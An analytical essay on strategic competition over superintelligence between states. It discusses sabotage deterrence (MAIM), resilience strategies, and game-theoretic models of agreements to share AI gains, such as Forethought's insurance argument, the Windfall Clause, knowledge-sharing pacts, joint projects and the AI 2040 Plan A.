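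Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state, because the state would have to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research. It might also choose a safer method than a recursion if rivals specifically threatened recursions. And if it ignored every warning, its rivals would learn how determined it was. The formula suggests that the extra spending would rarely be decisive. To deter a state that had a 50 percent chance of being stopped and faced no further damage, protection and research together would have to cost half of what superintelligence is worth. But *V* = 100 describes a government that expects to rule the world. A government would be much easier to deter if it expected less, feared losing control of its own system, or disliked gambling with a huge investment.

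### Would it stay limited?

A state that sabotages a nuclear-armed rival's AI project risks retaliation, so it would need to care a great deal about stopping that project. It is unclear whether China cares that much. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks the argument that China would act into steps. He gives the first step about a 70 percent chance of being right, and no higher partly because Chinese officials may still find talk of decisive advantages too futuristic. If the argument had three steps, each with a 70 percent chance of being right, the whole argument would have a 34 percent chance.

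Chinese officials are worried about American AI. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, mentions that China's state security minister had just written that it poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. But this is a fear of hacking, not yet of permanent defeat. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model.

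If both governments did become frightened enough, Rehman and colleagues expect them to watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Each would know that the other was ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also prevent the attack, so a nervous rival would want to strike early. They call this a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also object that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive".

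Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and sabotage would be self-defence. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make states dangerous to each other even if nobody had thought of MAIM. This is partly right, because the fear does come from the race. But a policy of sabotage would also require each state to plant malicious software in the other's networks in peacetime, and a state that discovered the software could not tell whether an attack was about to begin. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope that governments will come to accept sabotage in self-defence as legitimate, but that would make both justified and mistaken attacks easier to excuse.

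They argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. Secrecy may help to contain a conflict, since a victim that can pass off the sabotage as an accident is under less pressure to retaliate. But Mueller, in his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that hidden attacks are hard to punish, so threats of retaliation do little to prevent them. A victim may also blame the wrong country. American and Chinese experts warn in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. That decision becomes harder as AI agents break into networks on their own more often.

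States could also lose the milder options on the ladder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid extreme protection. But security weak enough for a rival to sabotage a project also makes the project's AI easier to steal, and another part of *Superintelligence Strategy* aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

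### Making an attack pointless

Many of the critics would instead protect AI projects. Mueller's chapter describes three ways to avert an attack: make it unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive through openness or shared technology. He and David Frelinger later developed the first into the AGI Rideout strategy mentioned in the previous section.

Frelinger and Mueller's strategy aims to keep as many choices open for the United States as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Its two main parts are making the AI industry able to survive attacks and developing countermeasures quickly as rivals find new military uses for AI. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous online review, the plan includes a new agency for such countermeasures and an intelligence centre for AI. The countermeasures deal with what happens if the rival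 succeeds in getting AGI, which MAIM does not address. A state that expects it can defend itself against a rival with AGI has less reason to stop the rival from getting it.

Both sides of this dispute use the Cold War as a model. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses its lesson, because nuclear peace depended on making a first strike useless, while MAIM depends on being able to strike first. His own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. The most important part is protection for the whole society, including dispersed data centres, much better cybersecurity and plans for running essential services during a disruption. Mazarr accepts that the promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other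 too little.

Resilience could also reduce the value of coming first. A July 2026 RAND paper argues that countries or companies that lose the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if they were somewhat better at withstanding the accidents and disruption that AI causes. The loser would then have some hope of catching up, even without a treaty.

All of this works best if AI's power grows gradually. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no one could gain total control at any single moment. The anonymous review objects that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, surviving the change might only postpone a state's decline into irrelevance. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might then prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their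 models.

The example from the last section shows when that warning applies. For a state about to lose its power, peace was worth 1, war was worth 5 − *c*, and a raid that preserved equality with probability *s* was worth 5*s* − 1. If the raid does not lead to war, the state's best choices are as follows.

| Chance that a raid works | War costs 2 | War costs 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Raid (3.5) | Raid (3.5) |
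| 30% | War (3) | Peace (1) |

Protecting the data centres leads to war instead of a raid if war would do fairly little damage, and to peace if war would destroy almost everything. China and the United States, with their nuclear arsenals, are probably in the right-hand column, which favours the RAND strategies. The left-hand column better fits a rival facing a country without nuclear weapons. Supporters of MAIM would add that a leader who expects a raid will not start the project, so the top row is peaceful too. This holds only if the threat is strong enough to deter the leader, which the evidence on sabotage makes doubtful.

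### Keeping computers exposed as part of a deal

Vulnerability to sabotage may be more useful after rivals have reached an agreement. MIRI recommends setting the red line earlier, at things outsiders can see, such as the factories that make advanced chips or the concentration of chips in large data centres. The threat of sabotage would then prevent dangerous AI development from starting, but it would also delay some of AI's benefits.

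*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the forecasting group behind Gan's worked example, the AI Futures Project, combines a treaty with the threat of sabotage. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. The countries deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction", in which each leaves its computing hardware open to destruction by the others. All AI research is public, which the AI Futures Project says would let governments understand what is happening and enforce limits.

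This avoids two of MAIM's main difficulties. States rely much less on guesswork by spies because they have inspectors and published research, and a state crosses the line when it breaks agreed rules or expels the inspectors. Hardware exposed to sabotage makes the deal more stable, because a state that left it to race would soon lose the machines it needed. If that state had published all its research until then, it would also have no secret methods to fall back on.

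Suppose a state that breaks the deal needs 12 months to build superintelligence with all its computers. After one month, the others destroy 90 percent of them. If progress is proportional to computing power, the remaining 11 months of work now take 110 months. If half the computers survived because the state had hidden them in advance, the work would take only 22 months, so the regime depends on finding secret data centres. It also depends on a fast response, especially as methods improve. By the late 2030s, better methods might have cut the original 12 months to two, and the same attack after one month would leave the state only ten months from superintelligence.

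The enforcers would have to be willing to accept serious losses themselves. If destruction is mutual, a country that attacks another's data centres will probably lose its own, and by then much of its economy may run on them. It might therefore ignore a small violation, and then another. To make this less likely, treaty partners could agree beforehand on small penalties for small breaches, such as shutting down a fixed share of the offender's chips, so that they have an option between ignoring a breach and attacking data centres.

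## Why would rivals agree in advance to share the gains?

The threat of sabotage is meant to make a bid for superintelligence less attractive, while an agreement to share the gains would make losing the race less terrible. Rivals might sign one for the same reason that people insure their houses. Insurers sell policies while nobody knows whose house lightning will strike, but not after the strike. Similarly, two states that do not know which of them will win can each give up part of a possible victory in return for protection against defeat, but a state that has already won no longer needs that protection.

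Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through this argument for the United States and China. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.

### A gamble worth 100 units

In Forethought's example, each of two states has 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other will keep 1. Each has an even chance of winning. With a deal, each gets 5,000.

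The gamble yields 5,000.5 units on average, so sharing doesn't raise either state's average. The deal helps because the states are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Forethought assumes each state values resources by their logarithm, so every tenfold increase adds one point of value. Going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

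On this scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 points and 1 unit is worth 0. The race gives each state an even chance of either outcome, which is worth 2 points, the same as a sure 100 units. The deal gives each state 5,000 units, fifty times as much. Each state would accept any share slightly above 100 units, so they have about 9,800 units to bargain over, and both prefer any division between 1:99 and 99:1 to the race.

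Each state's disagreement point, which is what it expects to get without a deal, is worth 100. This value depends heavily on what happens to the loser. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, perhaps because its nuclear weapons protected it, the gamble would be worth 1,000 to each state. Insurance would then be less valuable, but 5,000 would still be much better than the gamble.

### When one side is likely to win

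If the United States has a probability *p* of winning, the gamble is worth 10^(4*p*) units to it and 10^(4(1 − *p*)) to China, and each will refuse anything less. Forethought calls what remains of the 10,000 units after both receive these minimums the surplus.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US will accept | Least China will accept | Surplus, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98% |
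| 70% | 631 | 16 | 94% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 9% |

Some deal is better for both sides unless one is certain to win, but the favourite demands a larger share as its chance of winning rises. If *p* is the United States' chance of winning, it accepts an equal split only if 4*p* is at most log₁₀ 5,000, or about 3.7, so *p* can be at most 92 percent. The same limit applies to China, so both accept an equal split when each has between about an 8 and 92 percent chance of winning.

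A state that would accept half the gains might still hold out for more. If the United States had an 88 percent chance of winning the race, it would prefer half to racing, but it would also know that China would prefer even 4 units to racing. The result of the bargaining would depend on patience, pride and what each government could defend at home.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting would let the two sides learn more about the technology, but they could also learn who is going to win, and that would destroy part of the insurance.

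Suppose two states have even odds today, but within a year one of them will become 90 percent likely to win. If they wait until then to make a deal, and each gets the least it will accept plus half of the surplus, the favourite gets 6,989 units and the other gets 3,011. Each state is equally likely to become the favourite, so with logarithmic values, waiting for that deal is worth the same to each of them today as a guaranteed 4,587 units. That is 8 percent less than the 5,000 each would get by signing now. If the race ended before they signed, each would have taken the original gamble, which is worth 100 units.

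Waiting looks different to a state that is already ahead. Suppose the United States now has an 80 percent chance of winning the race, and in a year that chance will be either 95 or 65 percent, with equal probability. The average is still 80 percent, as it should be if today's estimate already reflects everything the two states expect to learn.

| | Deal today, surplus split evenly | Value today of waiting for a deal next year | A better deal today |
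|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,789 | 6,503 | 6,600 |
| China | 4,211 | 2,981 | 3,400 |

The leader would rather wait than split today's surplus evenly, because its bargaining position will probably improve. The weaker state wants to sign quickly, and it can offer the leader 6,600 units now, a deal that leaves both better off than if they waited.

Forethought proves a general version of this result. The surplus falls more when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move the same distance toward even, so on average it shrinks. In the example, it falls from 8,409 units to an average of 6,633. This overstates what the two states lose by waiting, because they would still divide all 10,000 units next year. Most of the fall occurs because the leader can insist on more. Signing today would spare them the risk about next year's terms, and avoiding that risk is worth about 516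 units to the two of them together. Forethought is right that both can gain from an early deal, but the gain is modest if they are sure to reach a deal later. The main danger of delay is that they never reach one.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that public information can make everyone worse off if it arrives before they have insured each other. Inspections help rivals keep to an agreed pace, but they can also reveal who is ahead. If that happens before the two sides have agreed on their shares of the gains, the leader will ask for more, so rivals would do better to settle the shares before opening their laboratories.

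*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning within a country. Almost all Americans might now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain such power from AI, those people will have more reason to resist limits on that power.

One reply on the forum LessWrong to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of Forethought's paper, suggests that some kinds of agents would not need a deal in advance. The lucky ones might compensate the unlucky ones afterwards, as if they had all bought insurance. A government that had just lost the race could hardly count on this. A reader of the same summary in Forethought's newsletter doubted that a winner would honour even a signed deal, a problem that a later section examines.

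### Rivals who are willing to gamble

A logarithm describes a very cautious state. The table shows how the result changes if both states are bolder.

| How each state values resources | Sure amount worth as much as an even chance of 10,000 or 1 | Chances of winning at which both accept an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| By their logarithm | 100 | 8% to 92% |
| By their square root | 2,550 | 30% to 70% |
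| In proportion to their amount | 5,000.5 | None |
| By their square | 7,071 | None |

In the third row, each state values every unit equally, so it cares only about the average and gains nothing from an equal split. In the last row, the state prefers the gamble because the second 5,000 units are worth three times as much to it as the first 5,000.

A government that mainly wants safety and comfort for its people could get most of what it wants from a small share of 10,000 units, so it probably belongs near the top of the table. A government that wants to spread its way of life to as many planets as possible might find a use for every unit, so it has much less reason to insure.

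The risk of war or accidents gives bolder states a reason to agree. Suppose the race has a 10 percent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both states with nothing. A state that values every unit equally would value the gamble at about 4,500 units, and two such states would prefer any split between 45:55 and 55:45 to racing. As in Fearon's model of war, the range of acceptable deals is as wide as the expected loss a deal prevents. The states in the last row would accept an equal split only if the chance of disaster was at least 50 percent.

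These gains depend on the deal removing the danger. If two states agreed to share everything and then raced just as recklessly, they would run the same risk as before. Sharing would give them less reason to hurry, but they would also need rules about pace and safety to avoid accidents.

Rivals with different attitudes to risk can still make a deal, though usually an unequal one. Suppose a bold state values every unit of resources equally, while a cautious state values resources by their logarithm. The bold state needs at least 5,001 units and the cautious one needs slightly more than 100. Any division that meets both minimums is better for both states than an even-odds race. The cautious state accepts a smaller share in exchange for safety, so it has a reason to pretend to be bold. Bluffing can make the talks fail even though a good deal exists, as in the earlier example of an army that cannot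 prove its strength.

Forethought describes a similar trade between two people, Annie and Bob. The total is equally likely to be large, giving each of them 100 units, or small, giving each 10. Annie cares only about her average, while Bob values resources by their logarithm. Bob promises Annie 30 units if the total is large, and she promises him 8 if it is small. Her average rises from 55 to 66, and the sure amount that Bob would accept in place of his gamble rises from 31.6 to 35.5. States could make such trades because they are uncertain about how much AI will produce, as well as about who will control it.

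### Overconfident rivals

Forethought assumes that both states agree on the odds. In practice, each government may overestimate its own chances, for example because its advisers do not want to tell it that it is losing.

Suppose each state overestimates its own chance of winning by the same amount. With logarithmic values, both still accept an equal split as long as neither puts its chance above 92 percent. Both could be almost sure of victory and still share, because they fear the small remaining chance of ruin so much. With square-root values, the limit is 70 percent. If they value every unit equally and a deal would remove a 10 percent chance of disaster, the limit is 56 percent. Cautious states can therefore be much more overconfident than bold ones and still accept an equal split.

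Rivals may accept a deal that gives the winner more even when they would reject an equal split. Suppose each state values resources by their logarithm and believes it has a 95 percent chance of winning. It rates the race at 3.8 points and an equal split at 3.7, so both refuse the split. Now suppose the winner takes 8,000 units and the loser 2,000. Each state rates this deal at 0.95 × 3.90 + 0.05 × 3.30, or 3.87 points, and both accept. Each expects to receive the 8,000 and regards giving up the other 2,000 as a small sacrifice for insurance against losing. However, coming first still brings 6,000 more units than coming second, so both keep a strong reason to race.

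The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that no government can justifiably be confident of winning. A rival may have secret or stolen technology, intelligence reports may be wrong, and nobody knows how a conflict between advanced AI systems would go. These are good reasons for doubt, but leaders may be confident anyway. Roussel and colleagues warn that if states become sure that superintelligence is possible, the front-runner grows self-confident and the laggard desperate. The front-runner would then demand a larger share, although the laggard should welcome any reasonable offer.

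### Wanting to be ahead

A government may care more about its strength relative to its rival than about how much it has. Suppose it values the ratio between its resources and its rival's, with one point for each factor of ten. If the winner of the race ends up with 10,000 times as much as the loser, winning is worth 4 points, losing −4, and an equal split 0. One side's gain is always the other's loss, so no division can be better for both than the race. Both can gain by agreeing only if they face a shared danger, such as nuclear war.

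Most governments probably want both wealth and rank. If a state gives equal weight to its own resources and to the ratio of its resources to its rival's, winning is worth 8 points, losing −4 and an equal split 3.7. Two such states would both accept an equal split only if each had a 36 to 64 percent chance of winning. If they cared only about resources, the range would be 8 to 92 percent. A state that cared about both and was 70 percent likely to win would therefore insist on more than half.

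Unlike a desire to lead, fear of falling behind should make a government keen to share. A government that would hate to be dominated, but has little wish to dominate, would find losing much worse than −4 and winning not much better than a draw. Its rival may not be able to tell which motive it has, since both lead to the same military spending.

### Does abundance make sharing cheap?

Drexler thinks advanced AI could increase total resources so much that rivals would care much less about their exact shares. His 2024 essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, compares a modest increase with a thousandfold one, again using logarithms.

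Suppose two states have equal resources today. Each can accept half of a larger total, or try to seize nine tenths of it. If the attempt fails, the conflict destroys the growth and the state is left with what it has today. The table shows how many points each outcome adds to the state's present position.

| Growth of the total | Half | Nine tenths | Chance of success needed to justify trying |
|---|---|---|---|
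| 1.5 times | 0.18 | 0.43 | 41% |
| 2 times | 0.30 | 0.56 | 54% |
| 1,000 times | 3.00 | 3.26 | 92% |

With modest growth, a state can more than double its gain by seizing nine tenths instead of sharing, so the attempt is tempting even at poor odds. If growth is thousandfold, seizing that much adds less than a tenth to an already enormous gain, and few governments would risk losing all of it for that.

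The argument holds only if conflict puts the expansion itself at risk. If a failed attempt left the state with a tenth of the enlarged total, it would need a 73 percent chance of success to justify trying, whether the total grew 1.5 times or 1,000 times. Drexler doubts that logarithms capture how people feel about such sums. He notes that most people would be far keener to double an income of $100,000 than to double a windfall of $100 million, although a logarithm treats the two as equal. If he is right, abundance reduces greed more than the table suggests.

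The argument also depends on leaders judging the expansion as a single large step, as Drexler stresses. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and a government that looked only one doubling ahead would see the second row of the table each time. If AI progresses through many small advances, as Mazarr expects, rivals would have to agree about the whole expansion near its start for the argument to apply.

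Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* assigns payoffs to cooperation and domination. Each side gets 95 if both cooperate. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek it, each faces a gamble between roughly 100 and −100. Drexler writes that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate. But if the gamble is worth 0 on average, these payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by seeking domination whatever its rival does. It gets 100 instead of 95 if the rival cooperates, and 0 instead of −100 if the rival seeks domination.

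Abundance makes the temptation to seek domination small enough that a slight risk of defeat can remove it. If a bid for domination had more than a 2.5 percent chance of ending in defeat, a state would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival, and the game would become a stag hunt. But even if one bid in ten failed and the intended victim won, a state should cooperate only if it was at least 84 percent sure that its rival would too. Drexler accepts that abundance "doesn't address security", and he relies on inspections and better defences to create that trust.

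### What stays scarce

Some things that states fight over will remain scarce. The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues in *The Mirage of Abundance*, a forthcoming paper, that AI cannot end scarcity. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he concludes that conflicts of interest will persist, along with the incentives to misuse powerful AI.

He draws on the economist Fred Hirsch, whose 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth* introduced the term "positional goods". Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, defines them as scarce goods whose supply can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Nature limits the supply of some, such as beautiful landscapes. Others are scarce for social reasons. A status symbol loses its value when everybody has one, and only a few people can hold leading positions.

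Access to such goods depends on how much a buyer has compared with other buyers. If everyone in a town became ten times richer, the same people would still live in the houses with the best views, and those houses would cost much more. Hirsch saw this competition as wasteful because people work harder or study longer to get what once took less effort.

The same reasoning applies to states. A thousandfold increase in output would not create a second Taiwan or allow two countries to rank first in the world. If two powers wanted the same territory and were willing to spend all they had on it, the one with 60 percent of the resources could outspend the other however large the total became. Because some goods are fixed, even a government that doesn't value rank for its own sake has a reason to care about its share of resources. Drexler concedes part of this, saying that his small gap between 95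 and 100 may undervalue "reclaiming sacred national soil" and that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

But goods with a fixed supply do not always lead to conflict. As Tyssedal notes, competition is not strictly zero-sum when the supply is only nearly fixed. New technology might also provide substitutes for some kinds of land, such as farmland or mining sites. Where two states value a fixed good differently, the one that wants it less can give up its claim in return for something abundant, and greater total wealth makes it easier to offer generous payments. Such a trade will not work when both states want the same thing above all else, or when the territory's inhabitants reject it.

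Security is the hardest case, because a state with half of a vast total can still lose a war to a state with slightly more. The danger depends on the balance between attack and defence. Drexler believes AI could make defences strong enough to protect a state from a rival with far more resources. If he is right, states could safely accept unequal shares of income. If attack keeps the advantage, rivals will have to agree on limits to their forces as well as how to divide wealth, however rich both become.

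## What arrangements for sharing have been proposed?

An equal split between two powers is the simplest arrangement, but it does not specify what the winner would hand over or how. The more detailed proposals are for sharing something narrower, such as company profits, scientific knowledge or control of a single project.

### A pledge by companies

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise now to give away part of any enormous profits they make later. It suggests rates that work like income-tax brackets, with thresholds set as shares of world output so that they rise as the economy grows.

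| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Payments would begin when a company's annual profit passes 0.1 percent of world output, which is now about $120 trillion, so the threshold today would be roughly $120 billion. The most profitable technology companies already earn that much, but at their current profits they would owe only 1 percent of the amount above the threshold. In an example from the paper, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion, and gives away $488 billion, or just under 10 percent of its profit. The money would be used to benefit humanity broadly, with priority given to addressing harms that AI causes, such as lost jobs.

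The promise costs little today because any one company is unlikely to make such profits. For a company with a 1 percent chance of making them, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate an expected cost of about $650 million, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Their stated assumptions seem to imply a figure closer to $1 billion, but a large technology company could afford either. O'Keefe and colleagues also think American directors could legally sign, because courts judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. The options were reasonable pay at the time, although they later brought him more than $5 billion.

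Would the pledge slow a race? Bova, Müller and Harack study this in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* by adding it to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which companies cut safety to get ahead. The winner gives away a share τ of its prize. Every company values a donated dollar at 1 − *w* dollars, so *w* is 0 for a company that likes charity as much as profit and 1 for a company that sees no value in it. The pledge changes the companies' safety choices as if it had multiplied their enmity by

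(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*w*).

In the earlier case, two equally matched companies know each other's capabilities and consider a rival's victory as bad as disaster. The formulas give these results for that case when *w* is 0.2.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Each company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.17 |
| 10% | 64% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 12% | 0.68 |
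| 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

The companies gain by giving the prize away because they would otherwise probably destroy it. In this example, they would sign even the full pledge if they valued a donated dollar at 17 cents or more. In a safer race, with a 23 percent chance of disaster, they would need to value it at at least 58 cents. Bova and colleagues conclude that companies have the most reason to sign when competition is most dangerous.

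However, the rates in the original proposal are too low to reduce the danger much. The company that earns $5 trillion gives away about 10 percent, which lowers the danger in the table by only three percentage points. Companies would have to give away most of the prize to make a race much less dangerous, but even one whose profit equalled the whole world's output would give away only 47 percent. O'Keefe and colleagues chose low rates partly so that companies that signed could still compete with those that did not.

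Bova and colleagues also find that companies often have more reason to sign once they know who is ahead. Suppose the leader can win only by cutting safety so far that it has a 40 percent chance of avoiding disaster. With *w* at 0.2, a pledge of 65 percent would let it take full care and would raise its expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.87. This is compatible with Forethought's result that a leader demands more as its odds improve, because Forethought's leader signs to protect itself in case it loses, whereas this one signs so that the runner-up won't force it to cut safety. A leader so far ahead that it can already take full care gains nothing by signing.

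Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge should take effect only when every competitor has joined, so that no company is put at a disadvantage by signing alone. But then a single company, perhaps in another country, can block it by refusing. Valenti, in *The Intelligence Dividend*, writes that the clause has mostly gone unused since it was published. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, argues instead for a global dividend system, which would pay out the gains of concentrated AI wealth more directly.

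O'Keefe and colleagues hope that sending money abroad would make countries compete less fiercely for AI's benefits. It might if those countries want income, but a foreign company's donations would do little to reassure a government that fears military defeat.

### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

A leader could also compensate its rival by sharing knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact between two states researching AI. In the model, the first state to make a decisive breakthrough gains a lasting benefit and the other suffers a lasting loss. Research also causes accidents that harm both.

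Under the pact, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on. The leader is guaranteed to arrive first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying to develop it. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one state is trying anything new.

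The pact is self-enforcing only if each side prefers it to a race. In one of Stafford and Trager's worked examples, whether both sides prefer the pact depends on the size of the gap.

| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Prefers to share | Race |
| 2 | Prefers the pact | Prefers to share | Pact holds |
| 3 or more | Prefers the pact | Prefers not to share | Race |

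The pact fails when the gap is very small because the laggard thinks it can win, and when the gap is large because the leader sees no need to share with a rival that is unlikely to catch up. With other numbers, the pact holds over a wider range of gaps, but whenever ordinary advances are valuable enough to keep even a distant laggard in the race, the leader may need to feel some threat before it will share. In the example, a state loses four times as much per period if it loses the race as it gains if it wins. If the loss is only as large as the gain, the pact fails at every gap, because the leader no longer minds a race enough to share in order to avoid one.

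Sharing knowledge can sustain a deal in cases where cash payments would fail. If the leader paid cash, it would keep pulling ahead until the laggard could no longer threaten it, and then it would stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and go back to racing shortly before that point. The leader would foresee that too and stop paying even earlier, and so on back to the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to resume the race, so the leader continues to have a reason to honour the deal. In other cases only cash works, for instance when discoveries come so slowly that the payments would last a long time anyway.

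Stafford and Trager find that the pact can hold without perfect inspections. In some cases, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. In others, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule.

The pact depends on the breakthrough seeming distant. In the example, the leader working alone takes 25 periods on average to reach it, so the laggard can expect free technology for a long time. If both sides believed that the next discovery might be decisive, the promise of future technology would be worth much less. Many people in AI now expect AGI within a few years, so this is a poor time for the pact unless another agreement slows the race first.

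The bigger problem comes at the end, when the leader does not share its last discovery and the laggard bears its loss from then on. The laggard in the model cannot go to war, but a real state that had accepted certain defeat in exchange for years of useful technology might reconsider as defeat approached. Powell's model suggests it would then have a strong reason to attack. A pact to share knowledge would therefore need a second promise about what the winner does afterwards.

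Stafford and Trager use the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as their historical example. The United States and the Soviet Union first wanted only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade objected to a permanent division between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. From 1967 the superpowers revised the draft treaty to promise help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now make nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

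It is hard to say how much of this the bargain achieved. Many of the countries that gave up weapons also had American or Soviet protection, and Stafford and Trager cite a historian who denies that the treaty was a trade in technology at all. Some studies find that countries that receive help with civilian nuclear technology are more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. North Korea joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. AI is also harder to divide into safe and dangerous parts than nuclear technology, because the chips and methods that speed up drug research could also speed up research on AI itself.

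### One project for both rivals

Goldstein and Salib propose that rival powers develop AGI jointly. If both governments get it on the same day from the same project, neither can use it to disarm the other first. Winning and losing the race are then worth the same, so in Abraham and colleagues' model neither state has a reason to speed up, however valuable AGI may be.

In a joint project, two governments would each contribute chips and researchers, and the most capable systems might run only if both consented. Each government would learn the other's best methods and could use them in a secret project of its own, so the two would still need some way to find hidden data centres. Requiring consent from both also gives each a veto, which it could use to extract concessions on Taiwan or trade.

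Other proposals include more countries. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits among themselves and ban such work everywhere else. Forethought's essay *How to Make the Future Better* suggests a multilateral project because it would be risky for any single country to become dominant. Even a democracy could become autocratic once its government no longer needs human workers or soldiers. The essay adds that such efforts could worsen an arms race if governments handle them badly.

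A shared AGI project that left out the main rival would probably not end the race. Intelsat, the consortium that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, began in 1964 with the United States holding 61 percent. Dozens of countries joined because they got a service they could not have built alone, and their shares grew with their use of it. But the Soviet Union stayed out and founded a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. The two satellite networks could coexist peacefully, but an American-led AGI project without China would still be racing against it.

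The closest precedent for a joint monopoly is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working.

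The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. A UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The American plan put nearly all of the early risk on the weaker side, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had a monopoly. The authority's other members would mostly have been American allies. The Soviet Union was also only three years from its first nuclear test, so it could expect to end the monopoly on its own. Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any terms.

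### Plan A: a shared speed limit

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026. It is a story in which the United States makes good decisions and other countries follow their own interests. In the story, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains the agreement step by step. Its author, Scott Alexander, helped write parts of the scenario. Under the agreement, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few factories can make them. They trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, and move them into licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of the chips.

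The two governments then set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together. Existing companies keep training and selling AI below the ceiling, and people everywhere can use it. In the mid-2030s, the governments pause the increases when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. They keep the expert-level systems in guarded data centres and use them to work on making more powerful AI safe and on many other problems.

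Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, all AI research is public, so dozens of companies around the world catch up. The leading American laboratories lose the most, giving up their secrets and their lead. The project accepts this loss so that the winning company's leaders don't have sole control of superintelligence.

Plan A directly addresses the side that is behind, which undermined joint restraint in Roussel and colleagues' model. Under a shared ceiling, China would tie a race it is now losing, and the United States would give up a probable victory in return for more time to make AI safe. The threat of having its chips destroyed if it cheated would help keep each country to these terms.

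Alexander argues against stopping AI development altogether on the grounds that agreements do not last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the United States left the Iran nuclear deal within three years. The hidden 1.5 percent of chips would also become more dangerous as methods improved, although the AI Futures Project thinks a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

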